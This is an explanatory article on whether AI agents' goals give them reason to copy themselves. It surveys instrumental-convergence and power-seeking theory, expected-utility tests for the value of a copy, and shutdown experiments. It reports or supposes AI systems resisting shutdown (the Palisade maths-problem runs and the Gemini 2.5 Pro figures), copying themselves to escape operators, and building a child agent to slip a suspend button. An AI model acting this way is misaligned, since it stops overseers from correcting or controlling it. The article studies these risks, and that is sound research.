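# Goals that give an AI agent no reason to copy itself

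## Why an AI agent might want copies of itself

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, observing the results and choosing its next action based on them. It may write and run programs, send messages, spend money or control a machine. Because an agent is software, it can be copied exactly, and several writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would copy itself without being told to, whatever its designers built it for. They reason that more copies get more done and that the work continues if one copy is switched off. The argument is persuasive for many goals, but it depends on assumptions about the agent's goal that are partly or entirely false in some cases.

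Some existing AI systems can copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes tests in which AI systems built on language models completed a self-replication task from beginning to end. Earlier evaluations had tested only the component skills, and systems fell short on some of them. The researchers assigned the task, so the result shows what such systems can do, but whether an agent would copy itself unasked depends on its goal.

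### Goals, utility and instances

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. For an agent whose only final goal is to win at chess, a supply of electricity is an instrumental goal. Economists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent seldom knows how an action will turn out, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A plan with an even chance of ten wins or none has an expected utility of five wins, so an agent that maximises expected utility would choose a plan with six certain wins instead.

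In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) used a theorem from economics to explain why an AI agent might be expected to maximise something. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy only to end up where they started. The theorem describes an ideal, and it is unclear how closely present-day agents approach it. Arguments from expected utility show what an agent has reason to do if it pursues its goal consistently, but they don't predict what it will do.

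An instance is one running process of an AI model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working on). A copy is another instance of the same agent, with the same instructions and the same weights (the numbers that training has fixed inside the model), that the agent itself has caused to exist. If a company starts a thousand instances of its model, the agent has made no copies. A helper agent is one that the first agent builds or recruits to serve its goal and that is not a copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal supervision of agents, uses "replicant" for both copies and subagents with a different function. That makes sense for a registrar, since both need registering, but a study of motives has to separate them because a goal can make copies worthless and leave helpers as useful as before.

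### The chess robot

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, steal resources, break into other machines, and copy itself unless its designers took great care.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would win no more games if somebody unplugged it, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent that. Damage would also reduce its wins, which gives it reason to store its data redundantly and, because damage usually strikes in one place, to disperse that data. Making copies of itself extends this precaution to the whole system, since losing one copy is less catastrophic when many are running. The slides for an earlier presentation, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), give a simpler reason, which is that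 more copies can play more chess.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, counted replication among the universal drives, along with self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency.

He also wrote that replicated systems might together create more utility than a single one, "depending on the precise formulation of their goals". For the chess robot, the value of copies depends on whose wins its utility function counts. If it counts only games won by the original program on the original hardware, a copy's win on another machine adds nothing. If it also counts wins by any system derived from the original, every copy that plays can add to the total. If it counts good chess by anybody, copies are useful, but so is any other strong program, and the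 robot might do best to hand its computer over to a better player. The slides define utility as the sum of the ratings of "opponents it beats", but "it" is ambiguous, so it is unclear which of these functions the robot has.

The narrowest version of the goal counts only the games that the original agent plays. This removes the agent's reasons to make copies that play at other boards, but it strengthens its reasons to protect itself, because nothing can replace it.

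*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) includes the same condition. Its advice to make copies applies if your goal is good chess and "you can play more chess by making copies of yourself". Omohundro granted that the drives do not apply to certain "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but set these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. That dismissal is too hasty for the question of copying, because ordinary goals can also give an agent no reason to copy itself. Examples include a job with an end, a deadline, or a duty that falls on one particular worker.

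### Instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values because these would raise their chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He avoided the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. He noted that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among humans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

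Bostrom discussed five instrumental values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Copying is not one of the five, but it can be a means to them. Bostrom mentioned it most directly when discussing the preservation of goals. Humans tend to put survival first, but software agents can easily switch bodies or create exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular implementation need not matter much to them. An agent's goal has to last for its purposes to be served. Bostrom even suggested that in a population of such agents, it might be better to tell individuals apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

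An agent that cares about a state of the world can accept the end of its own process as long as something with the same goal continues elsewhere. The usual picture of self-preservation, a machine guarding its own off switch, may therefore be wrong for software. Omohundro argued, however, that replicated systems will usually still want to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Exact copies should have little of this doubt about each other at first, though it could grow as they work on different tasks and gather different information.

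### What a copy is good for

The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom run several benefits together, and a goal may remove some of them without touching the rest.

The most obvious reason an AI agent might want copies of itself is to get more done. Two robots playing at two boards win more games than one. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copyability among the co-operative advantages of digital minds, along with perfect co-operation and the transfer of skills. An employer who wants a second skilled worker has to find or train one, whereas a copied agent already has everything the first one learned in training.

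An agent might want copies of itself to finish sooner, even when it does not need more output. For example, an agent that needs exactly a hundred documents translated could divide them among its copies. Finishing sooner matters if there is a deadline, if a rival may finish first, or if the agent values early results more highly. Copies do not save time when each step has to wait for the one before.

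Copies also insure against loss. Machines crash, and operators delete processes by mistake or on purpose. A second instance with the same goal can take over, unless whatever destroyed the first destroyed it too.

An agent might also want copies to check its work. One instance can catch another's mistakes, and there is no obvious point at which the agent would be completely certain it had succeeded. Bostrom noted that even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep testing whether it had really made them. However, exact copies are rather poor checkers, because they share the same weights and so probably many of the same blind spots. A different system might be a better checker.

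Finally, a copy can continue after the original stops. This differs from keeping a copy as insurance against a possible loss, because here the agent expects to stop. An instance that will be shut down when its task ends, but cares about what happens afterward, has a use for a successor even if nothing goes wrong. It has no such use for one if everything it cares about happens before the shutdown.

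### What a copy costs

Copying an agent's file takes few resources, but running the copy takes computing power. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on economic institutions for artificial agents, includes this constraint in a small simulation where sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their route planners serve customers whose sixty-four tasks compete for four slots of computing time. In such a market, another planner doesn't increase the number of routes finished at once unless it brings computing power with it. An agent that copies itself must take that power from its own work, pay for it, or get it from somebody else.

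It is open to dispute how long the need for resources will hold agents back. Bostrom expected mature technology to make resources so easy to acquire that expansion could remain worthwhile even at steeply declining returns. He had in mind a superintelligence that builds self-reproducing space probes. He allowed that investing in more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't acquire them easily.

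Instances also have to coordinate by dividing the work, exchanging results and avoiding doing the same thing twice, which tends to take more effort as their number grows.

An agent that copies itself also risks detection, unless its operators permit copying. Unauthorised copies use hardware that somebody owns and may be watching, and an operator who finds one may shut down the original too. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes rules that would deliberately increase this risk. They would bar an agent from acting through an unregistered copy in any governed transaction, including those that supply computing power, payment and data, and could require registered agents to report unregistered ones they meet.

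Copies may also malfunction or compete. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys theorems about what AI systems cannot do. According to one, if someone mistakenly clones a self-interested agent A into an agent B, neither can perfectly control the other. "Self-interested" here means that the agent identifies itself with its own embodiment. Two such agents have identical code but different interests, because each looks after a different machine. Agents that both want the same state of the world have less reason to compete, so the danger of rivalry depends on the goal.

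### A test for the value of a copy

All this can go into one comparison. Let EU(n) be the agent's expected utility when n instances are running, and let c be the cost to the agent of one more, in the same units. The marginal value of a copy is then

D(n) = EU(n+1) − EU(n) − c.

A goal gives an agent nothing to gain from copies when D(n) is zero or less for every n from 1 upwards.

Computing power and similar outlays belong in c. Conflicts, malfunctions and the danger of discovery worsen the expected outcome, so they already lower EU(n+1) and should not be counted again in c. c includes only what matters to the agent's own goal. If the chess robot is indifferent to its owner's electricity bill, the bill does not count, however large it is. The use the agent could otherwise have made of the same resources does count. Omohundro described a rational system as shifting resources among its parts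 until each contributes equally at the margin, and a prospective copy is another possible use of those resources.

Suppose an agent has a single task, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Any surviving instance can complete the task, and each instance independently has a 10 per cent chance of being lost first. One instance succeeds with probability 0.9, two with 0.99 and three with 0.999. The net gain from adding a copy to n instances is D(n) = 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ − c, where c is the value lost by making the copy. Before subtracting c, each copy adds a tenth as much as the one before. If c is 0.1, even the first copy isn't worth making. If c is 0.001, the agent should make two copies. If c is zero, it should keep making copies indefinitely, although the hundredth adds almost nothing to its chance of success.

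An agent can therefore pass the test in two ways. The first is that copies don't raise its expected utility at all, so the price of computing is irrelevant. The second is that copies do raise it, but by less than they cost. An agent that passes in the second way may fail later if hardware gets cheaper or it finds some it can use for free, so a designer should trust the first way much more.

The words "for every n" also matter, because a job might need three instances working at once. The first copy would then bring a loss and the second a large gain, so D(1) alone would wrongly suggest that the agent had no reason to copy itself. If every D(n) is zero or less, no batch of copies can bring a net gain, because the gain from a batch is the sum of the separate terms. The condition also covers agents that operators already run in large numbers.

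An agent can have nothing to gain from copies without being averse to them. If D(n) is exactly zero, the agent is indifferent and might copy itself by accident, out of habit or because somebody asked. If D(n) is negative only because of c, the agent will not make a copy itself but has no objection to somebody else making one. An averse agent has a utility function that penalizes the existence of copies in itself. This could give it new and unwelcome instrumental goals, such as deleting copies or stopping its operators from starting new instances.

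An aversion to copying may also leave an agent wanting help. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined designers giving a system a revulsion against modifying itself, and suggested that the system might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not do itself. An agent that dislikes copies but still wants more done could likewise build other agents to help it. Helper agents therefore need a separate test, with the next helper in place of the next copy.

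### Which goals might remove which uses

The chess robot's goal is open-ended, meaning that with more resources the robot can always achieve more of it. A bounded goal has an upper limit to its utility, but the agent may approach that limit without ever reaching it, as in the example of the 10 per cent risk. An agent can fully achieve a satiable goal at some finite level, and going beyond that level adds nothing. A satisficer accepts any option above a set standard instead of looking for the best. An agent's horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. It might reach no further than one episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores a model and adjusts it to score higher. An indexical goal refers to the agent that holds it ("my reward"), so a copy's success does not count towards it.

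| Kind of goal or agent | Uses of a copy that might disappear | Uses that might remain |
|---|---|---|
| A task with an end | Output beyond the task; continuation once the task is complete | Speed, checking, and insurance until completion |
| A satiable goal | Output above the sufficient level | Insurance and continuation, if the level has to last; checking |
| A satisficer | Any use, if a plan without copies already meets the standard | Any use, if the agent happens to pick a plan with copies |
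| A short horizon | Continuation, and insurance against later losses | Output and speed within the horizon |
| An indexical goal | Output credited to the copy; continuation by a successor | Speed and checking, where the copy works for the original |

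## How far it has been shown that most goals favour copies

The goals in the table are exceptions only if most other goals do favour copies. Omohundro and Bostrom supported that claim with examples, which cannot establish what share of all goals favours copies. Several researchers have since tried to prove a similar claim mathematically. Their theorems cover avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but not self-copying. Whether they extend to copying depends on how a copy affects the agent's options.

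### Drawing a goal at random

The method treats the agent's goal as unknown. A researcher lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a random utility without favouring any in advance, and works out what an agent with those utilities would do. If one action is best under most of these random assignments, then "most goals" favour it in the sense these papers use.

Suppose an agent is working on some files and its operators will switch it off for good tonight. If it does not copy itself, the files stay as they are. If it copies itself to another machine, the copy can either extend the files tomorrow or delete them. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

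| Files stay as they are | Files extended | Files deleted | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Do not copy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Do not copy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Copy |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Copy |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Copy |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Copy |

Copying is best in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) made the same count for the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The player can walk into a ghost and die, or turn the other way and reach a cherry or an apple. Dying is best in two of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes.

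This tree leaves out the cost of a copy. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, and copying costs c on the same scale, the chance that the agent prefers to copy is 2/3 − c + c³/3. That is 67 per cent when copying is free, 57 per cent when c is 0.1 and 47 per cent when c is 0.2, so a fairly modest cost is enough to reverse the majority. But choosing a value for c means no longer treating the goal as unknown. The philosopher Gallow pointed out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a cost is something an agent does not want, so an assumption about costs is already an assumption about its desires.

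### Options and patience

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of count into theorems. They modelled the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

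The first result holds however patient the agent is, but only in very regular environments. Every course of events open after the action with fewer options must have a step-for-step counterpart after the other action, once we relabel the states. The agent must also have no other way into either set of states. The action with more options then tends to be optimal, which means that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the larger set of options as the smaller. The example of the files doesn't quite meet the step-for-step condition, because copying takes an extra step before anything happens to the files.

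The second result covers many more environments, but only for an agent that cares about its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends not to settle in any particular state if there are others where it could settle. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so the agent tends to avoid it. In the example, not copying leads to one final state and copying leads to two others, so the theorem applies and the agent tends to prefer copying. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares one random reward with another, so it is equally likely to prefer copying or not copying.

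Turner and colleagues measured the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over random goals. They showed that a more powerful state is not always worth going to. In one small environment, the more powerful of two states scores 3/4 and the other 2/3, but going to the more powerful one is optimal for only a third of random goals and a detour for the rest. Making a copy can be a detour in the same way. Gallow imagined an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and noted that gathering resources first would only delay the milk.

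These results apply to agents that act optimally in finite, fully observable environments, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal. It is enough for its decision procedure to be "retargetable", which means roughly that changing the values assigned to outcomes can change its choice. Many satisficers meet this condition. A procedure that always picks the same action does not, so if developers managed to build an agent that refused to copy itself whatever its task, the theorem would not apply to that refusal.

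It is also not obvious whether copying or waiting keeps more options open. Copying did in the example, because the operators were going to switch the agent off that night. But an agent that will still be running tomorrow can copy itself then, whereas it may be unable to recall a copy from somebody else's machine, and if the copy is discovered, both could be shut down. If so, waiting leaves the agent with more options, and the reasoning that favoured copying in the example counts against copying today.

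### The choices that follow a copy

Gallow used decision theory to study an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. He found that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. So if Sia had only to choose whether to copy herself, with no later choices to make, random desires would favour copying half the time. With three acts to choose from, such as working alone, copying herself and recruiting a helper, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best, provided that Sia may also care about which act she performs.

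He did find three biases. When the values follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, and averages of random numbers are rarely extreme, so such an act is seldom the best in a longer list. In many simple decisions she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Finally, she tends to choose acts that lead to more choices later. If somebody offers her a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will very probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting.

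These biases conflict in the case of copying. A copy can give an agent more choices later, as it did with the files. But it also leaves more to chance, since the agent can't be sure what the copy will encounter or whether the operators will find it. Gallow described the same conflict for power-seeking plans in general when replying to comments on a draft, and wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The bias towards keeping one's desires matters for copying mainly if the agent expects its operators to retrain it, because a stored copy would preserve the old goal.

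A bias towards options that leave more choices for later doesn't make an agent cautious. Gallow imagined an agent with random desires that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Random desires mostly favour roulette, because more plans begin that way. An agent that could either store a backup and finish, or risk its only instance to get further choices, would also tend to gamble. The bias therefore gives no general reason to expect agents to copy themselves as insurance.

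Gallow concluded that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. Bostrom had argued that because certain things would help with most goals, agents are likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more. Gallow found a bias towards only one of Bostrom's five instrumental values, the preservation of goals. An act may also be unlikely even if agents are biased towards it. People prefer round numbers, for example, but someone choosing a number between one and a billion probably won't choose 500,000,000.

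### When power cannot be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found more truth in the thesis. He measured an agent's power by the range of lotteries (sets of outcomes with their probabilities) it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If a position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost any agent will choose it and even take some risk to get it.

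A copy that uses no resources and that the agent can delete without a trace fits the first description, because the agent can always return to the situation it was in before. A copy that brings its own computing power and helps with any task might fit the second. Most copies will fit neither. A copy that takes computing power from the original or might alert the operators makes some outcomes easier to achieve and others harder.

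Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0 prefers the first option, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 5/6. An agent that gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 prefers the second option, which is worth 1/2 to it, while the first is worth 1/3.

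An agent with some spare computing power could face a similar choice. It might run a backup, which guards against the outcome it likes least, or let the original do more work, which makes its favourite outcome more likely. An agent that is easy to please will tend to prefer the backup, while one that is hard to please will tend to prefer the extra work. We would have to know which kind of agent is more common to say what most would do.

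Tarsney expected the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent might copy itself to help gain it. He expected the thesis to predict relatively little about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

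### Whether training draws goals at random

Counting possible goals is a poor guide to the goals that agents will actually have. Thorstad (2026) made this objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He was mainly criticising the argument that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity, which requires far more than a reason to make copies, but his objection to counting goals applies to copying too.

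Thorstad replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reply that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same, we have given up the method of counting states. The files example has the same weakness. Suppose the agent can choose among fifty names for the folder before the operators switch it off. There are now fifty outcomes without a copy and two with a copy, so about 96 per cent of random goals favour not copying. It's hard to believe that folder names make an agent so much less likely to copy itself, and the original four in six is no better as an estimate.

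Thorstad also argued that swapping an agent's values around is little evidence of how the agent might have turned out. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, while somebody with those two values swapped would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of possible villains, but does not make Thorstad more likely to have become one. In an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objected to the theorems' "designer neutrality", meaning that they ignore the choices designers make. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

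The best reply predates Thorstad's papers. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, counted only the goals that fit an agent's training, those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Training rewards don't determine the value of states the agent never visited, so we can shuffle those values and the goal will still fit. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or go on to any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. If it is patient enough, n/(n+1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. The argument also applies to an agent that never had a chance to copy itself in training. If it can now either stop for good or make a copy and so reach nine such states, nine-tenths of the goals that fit its training favour making the copy.

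This answers part of Thorstad's objection, since good behaviour in training need not carry over to new situations. However, Krakovna and Kramar also assumed that training picks at random among all the goals that fit it, and their own example counts against this assumption. Researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Training had left the goal unsettled, as the reply requires, but the agent kept doing something that had worked in training rather than pursuing a random goal in the new levels. An agent that has always stopped when its task was done might likewise keep stopping, even after it gains the ability to copy itself.

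To turn a count into a probability, we need to know how likely each goal is. In the file example, two of the six assignments favour not copying. If training made each of those two ten times as likely as each of the other four, the agent would have a 20/24 (83 per cent) chance of not copying itself, even though four of the six assignments would still favour copying. Training that rewarded ever more output could shift the probabilities the other way.

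Random draws can also miss whole classes of goals. In Gallow's model, each outcome gets a value from a continuous range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. But a satiable goal values all outcomes above a sufficient level equally. The model therefore gives such goals a probability of zero, although people often give them to software. Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find and asked critics what he should use instead. For trained agents, the answer depends on evidence about which goals training produces.

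## Tasks that can be finished

People often ask software agents to do tasks that can be finished, such as translating a hundred documents, repairing a fault in a program or booking a flight. Once the hundred documents are translated, another copy of the agent is useless, unlike another chess robot, which can always win more games. For such tasks, wanting more output gives the agent no reason to make more copies than the task requires.

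Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if all hundred documents end up correctly translated and 0 if they don't, however long it takes. Finishing early then has no value, but a copy could still help in two ways. It could translate the remaining documents if the agent crashed after the sixtieth, and it could find a page the agent had skipped without noticing. Both raise the probability of success, and there is nearly always some way to raise it a little further.

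### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom described in a footnote an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and correct any fault it finds. It can then repeat the tests, again and again, in case the earlier ones went wrong. Each batch of tests is worth much less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep testing until another action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom concluded that even this agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

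Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that its paperclips are right. Each test has a nine in ten chance of finding a fault if there is one, and the agent can repair any fault it finds. The first test raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, and the second raises it to 0.9999. The agent stops after one test if each test subtracts 0.005 from its utility, but it never stops if tests subtract nothing.

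Finishing a task also makes the condition for copying easier to meet. An agent with an open-ended goal that gives hardware to a copy loses the work it could have done on that hardware. Once the paperclip agent has made its 32 paperclips, it could use a spare computer only for more tests, so it loses almost nothing by giving the computer to a copy. It also has less to lose if the operators find the copy and shut everything down. The paperclips will probably still be there, and the agent loses only its chance to correct a mistake that it has probably not made. So although an end point removes the main benefit of copies, an agent that has reached it also has much less to lose by making them.

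It is less clear that the agent needs copies to run the tests. A single instance can keep counting the paperclips for as long as it runs. A copy helps if there is a deadline, if the tests need more computing power than one instance can use, or if the first instance may stop. Even then, the copy would be a poor checker because it would tend to miss the same errors as the original. Bostrom's example therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to gather resources and keep running than to copy itself.

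Restricting a goal to one place doesn't remove the reason to take extra precautions. Bostrom also considered a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out the best arrangement of that volume, and to build ever stronger defences around it.

### The broom and the cauldron

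*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk at Google, presents a similar argument using a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the long-term risks of AI, asked his audience to imagine that the broom runs a program. The program gives a high score to a full cauldron, with no bonus for extra buckets, and picks actions with a high expected score.

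Soares found two faults in the program. It leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, and it makes the broom push the expected score as high as it can. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full and has spare resources, it will look for ways to use them to become slightly more certain. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean the water has to stand slightly above the brim. Soares said that maximising an expectation makes the goal open-ended, even though it looks like a task because it is simple and bounded.

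The broom's goal of filling a cauldron is satiable if we judge it by outcomes, because a full cauldron gets the top score. But the broom has to choose between plans, and it can only estimate how each will turn out. The expected score of its plans can approach the maximum without ever reaching it, so an uncertain agent can still have a use for more resources even if its goal is satiable.

When Soares discussed how Mickey might switch the broom off, he noted that a system that expects a lower score after a shutdown has an incentive to prevent it, and that it might try to do so by copying itself to the internet. He then considered a broom whose score changes when somebody presses a suspend button, so that it then earns points for being suspended. If the definition of "suspended" has a loophole, the broom could satisfy it while a "child agent" it had built kept filling the cauldron. The broom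 would do this in case it was wrong about whether anyone had pressed the button. The child agent need not be a copy, so a ban on copies alone would not prevent this.

### When more effort stops being better

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same institute, proposed a stricter definition of a task. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition because it covers paperclips anywhere, at any future time.

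The broom fails it less obviously. Suppose that Mickey sets a deadline of 1 pm, and that the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then and 0 otherwise. The goal now concerns one cauldron and one morning, and an ordinary amount of water earns the highest possible utility. However, a careful reasoner never gives a probability of exactly 1 to a matter of fact, a principle that statisticians call Cromwell's rule. The broom's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupted, so it can't be entirely certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket makes it slightly more likely. There can then be an endless sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each requiring more effort than the last and each with a slightly higher expected utility:

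EU(π₁) < EU(π₂) < EU(π₃) < …

The broom might fill the cauldron, check it, add a bucket to be safe, start a second broom in case the first breaks down, and then start a hundred. Making copies is one way it can spend more effort. Yudkowsky's criterion for a true task is that the agent can't keep doing better and better, under its own standard for judging policies, by working harder and harder.

The rule "fill the cauldron at least 90 per cent full with at least 95 per cent probability" seems to meet this criterion. The 90 per cent, which was already in the utility function, limits how much water is worth having, and the 95 per cent limits how sure the broom has to be. A policy with a 99.9999 per cent chance of success satisfies the rule no better than one with a 96 per cent chance. Once the broom has an acceptable policy, extra buckets, tests and brooms can't make it more acceptable. The broom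 can carry out the policy and stop, even though it is still slightly unsure whether the cauldron is full enough.

Whether the task requires copies depends on the standard of reliability. Suppose that one broom has a 90 per cent chance of filling the cauldron before something breaks it, and that other brooms would fail independently. One broom doesn't meet the 95 per cent standard. Two have a 99 per cent chance, so the task requires one copy and gives no reason for a second. A standard of 90 per cent would require no copies, and one of 99.5 per cent would require two. If the designer demanded complete certainty, no number of brooms would be enough. A designer who wants an agent to finish a job without copying itself therefore has to set a standard that a single instance can meet.

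Arbital's entry calls the rule a task only "so far as we know". The rule doesn't forbid excess. Flooding the workshop would also fill the cauldron, as would a plan with a hundred brooms, and an agent that settles for good enough has no reason to prefer one acceptable plan to another. The rule also doesn't restrict what the broom does after 1 pm. In addition, a limited goal for the whole system may not limit every part of it. Arbital and Soares both gave the example of a subprocess that tries to make the best possible use of memory. Such a subprocess could keep finding uses for more machines even if the system as a whole had only one cauldron to fill.

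### How many instances one task is worth

For an agent that does maximise expected utility, the value of copies depends on whether they would fail together. In the earlier example, the task was worth 1 and each instance had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. The table compares that case with one in which most of the risk affects all instances together.

| Instances | Success, independent failures | Gain from the last instance | Success, mostly shared failures | Gain from the last instance |
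|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | – |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.9196 | 0.0196 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.92 | 0.00001 |

If each copy costs the agent 0.005 and failures are independent, the agent stops at three instances, because the fourth would add only 0.0009.

Independence is a generous assumption. A power cut can stop every instance in a building, an operator can cancel the whole project, and copies with the same weights can all misunderstand the same instruction. The right-hand side of the table assumes that such shared causes account for 0.08 of the 0.1 risk. If s is the probability of a shared failure and q is the chance that an instance fails by itself when there is no shared failure, the probability that n instances succeed is

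P(n) = (1 − s)(1 − qⁿ).

With s at 0.08, q must be about 0.022 to give a single instance its 10 per cent risk. A second instance then adds about 0.02 to the probability of success and a third adds almost nothing, so an agent that needs a gain of at least 0.005 to justify each copy stops at two instances. No number of copies can raise the probability above 0.92. If shared causes accounted for about 0.095 of the risk, even the second instance would add too little to justify making it.

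For many tasks, an agent and its copies probably share most of the risk of failure. An agent that repairs software is more likely to misunderstand the fault than to lose its machine halfway through, and a copy would probably misunderstand it too. Shared risk makes copies less valuable, but if copying carries no penalty, the agent still gains slightly from each one. Something else has to make it stop, such as a penalty for copying or a standard like Yudkowsky's 95 per cent.

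The value of copies as insurance is also limited when the task is finite. If one instance succeeds with probability p, any number of copies can together raise the probability of success by at most 1 − p, whatever causes the failures, so a more reliable agent has less to gain from copies. An agent that completes 99.5 per cent of its tasks can gain at most 0.005, so it has no reason to make copies if each one carries a penalty of 0.005. The chess robot's gain has no such limit, because each copy may win as many games as the original.

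### Agents interrupted before they finish

We can't extract a utility function from a language model, but researchers have given language models finite tasks and then tried to shut them down. These experiments are relevant to copying because an agent that resists being shut down before it finishes its task has the same reason to make a backup copy.

Palisade Research, an organisation that investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it learned that its next request would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models in the test, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user instructed them to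 comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a version of the same test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They applied a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its answers first.

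| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut the machine down | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown placed above all other instructions and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
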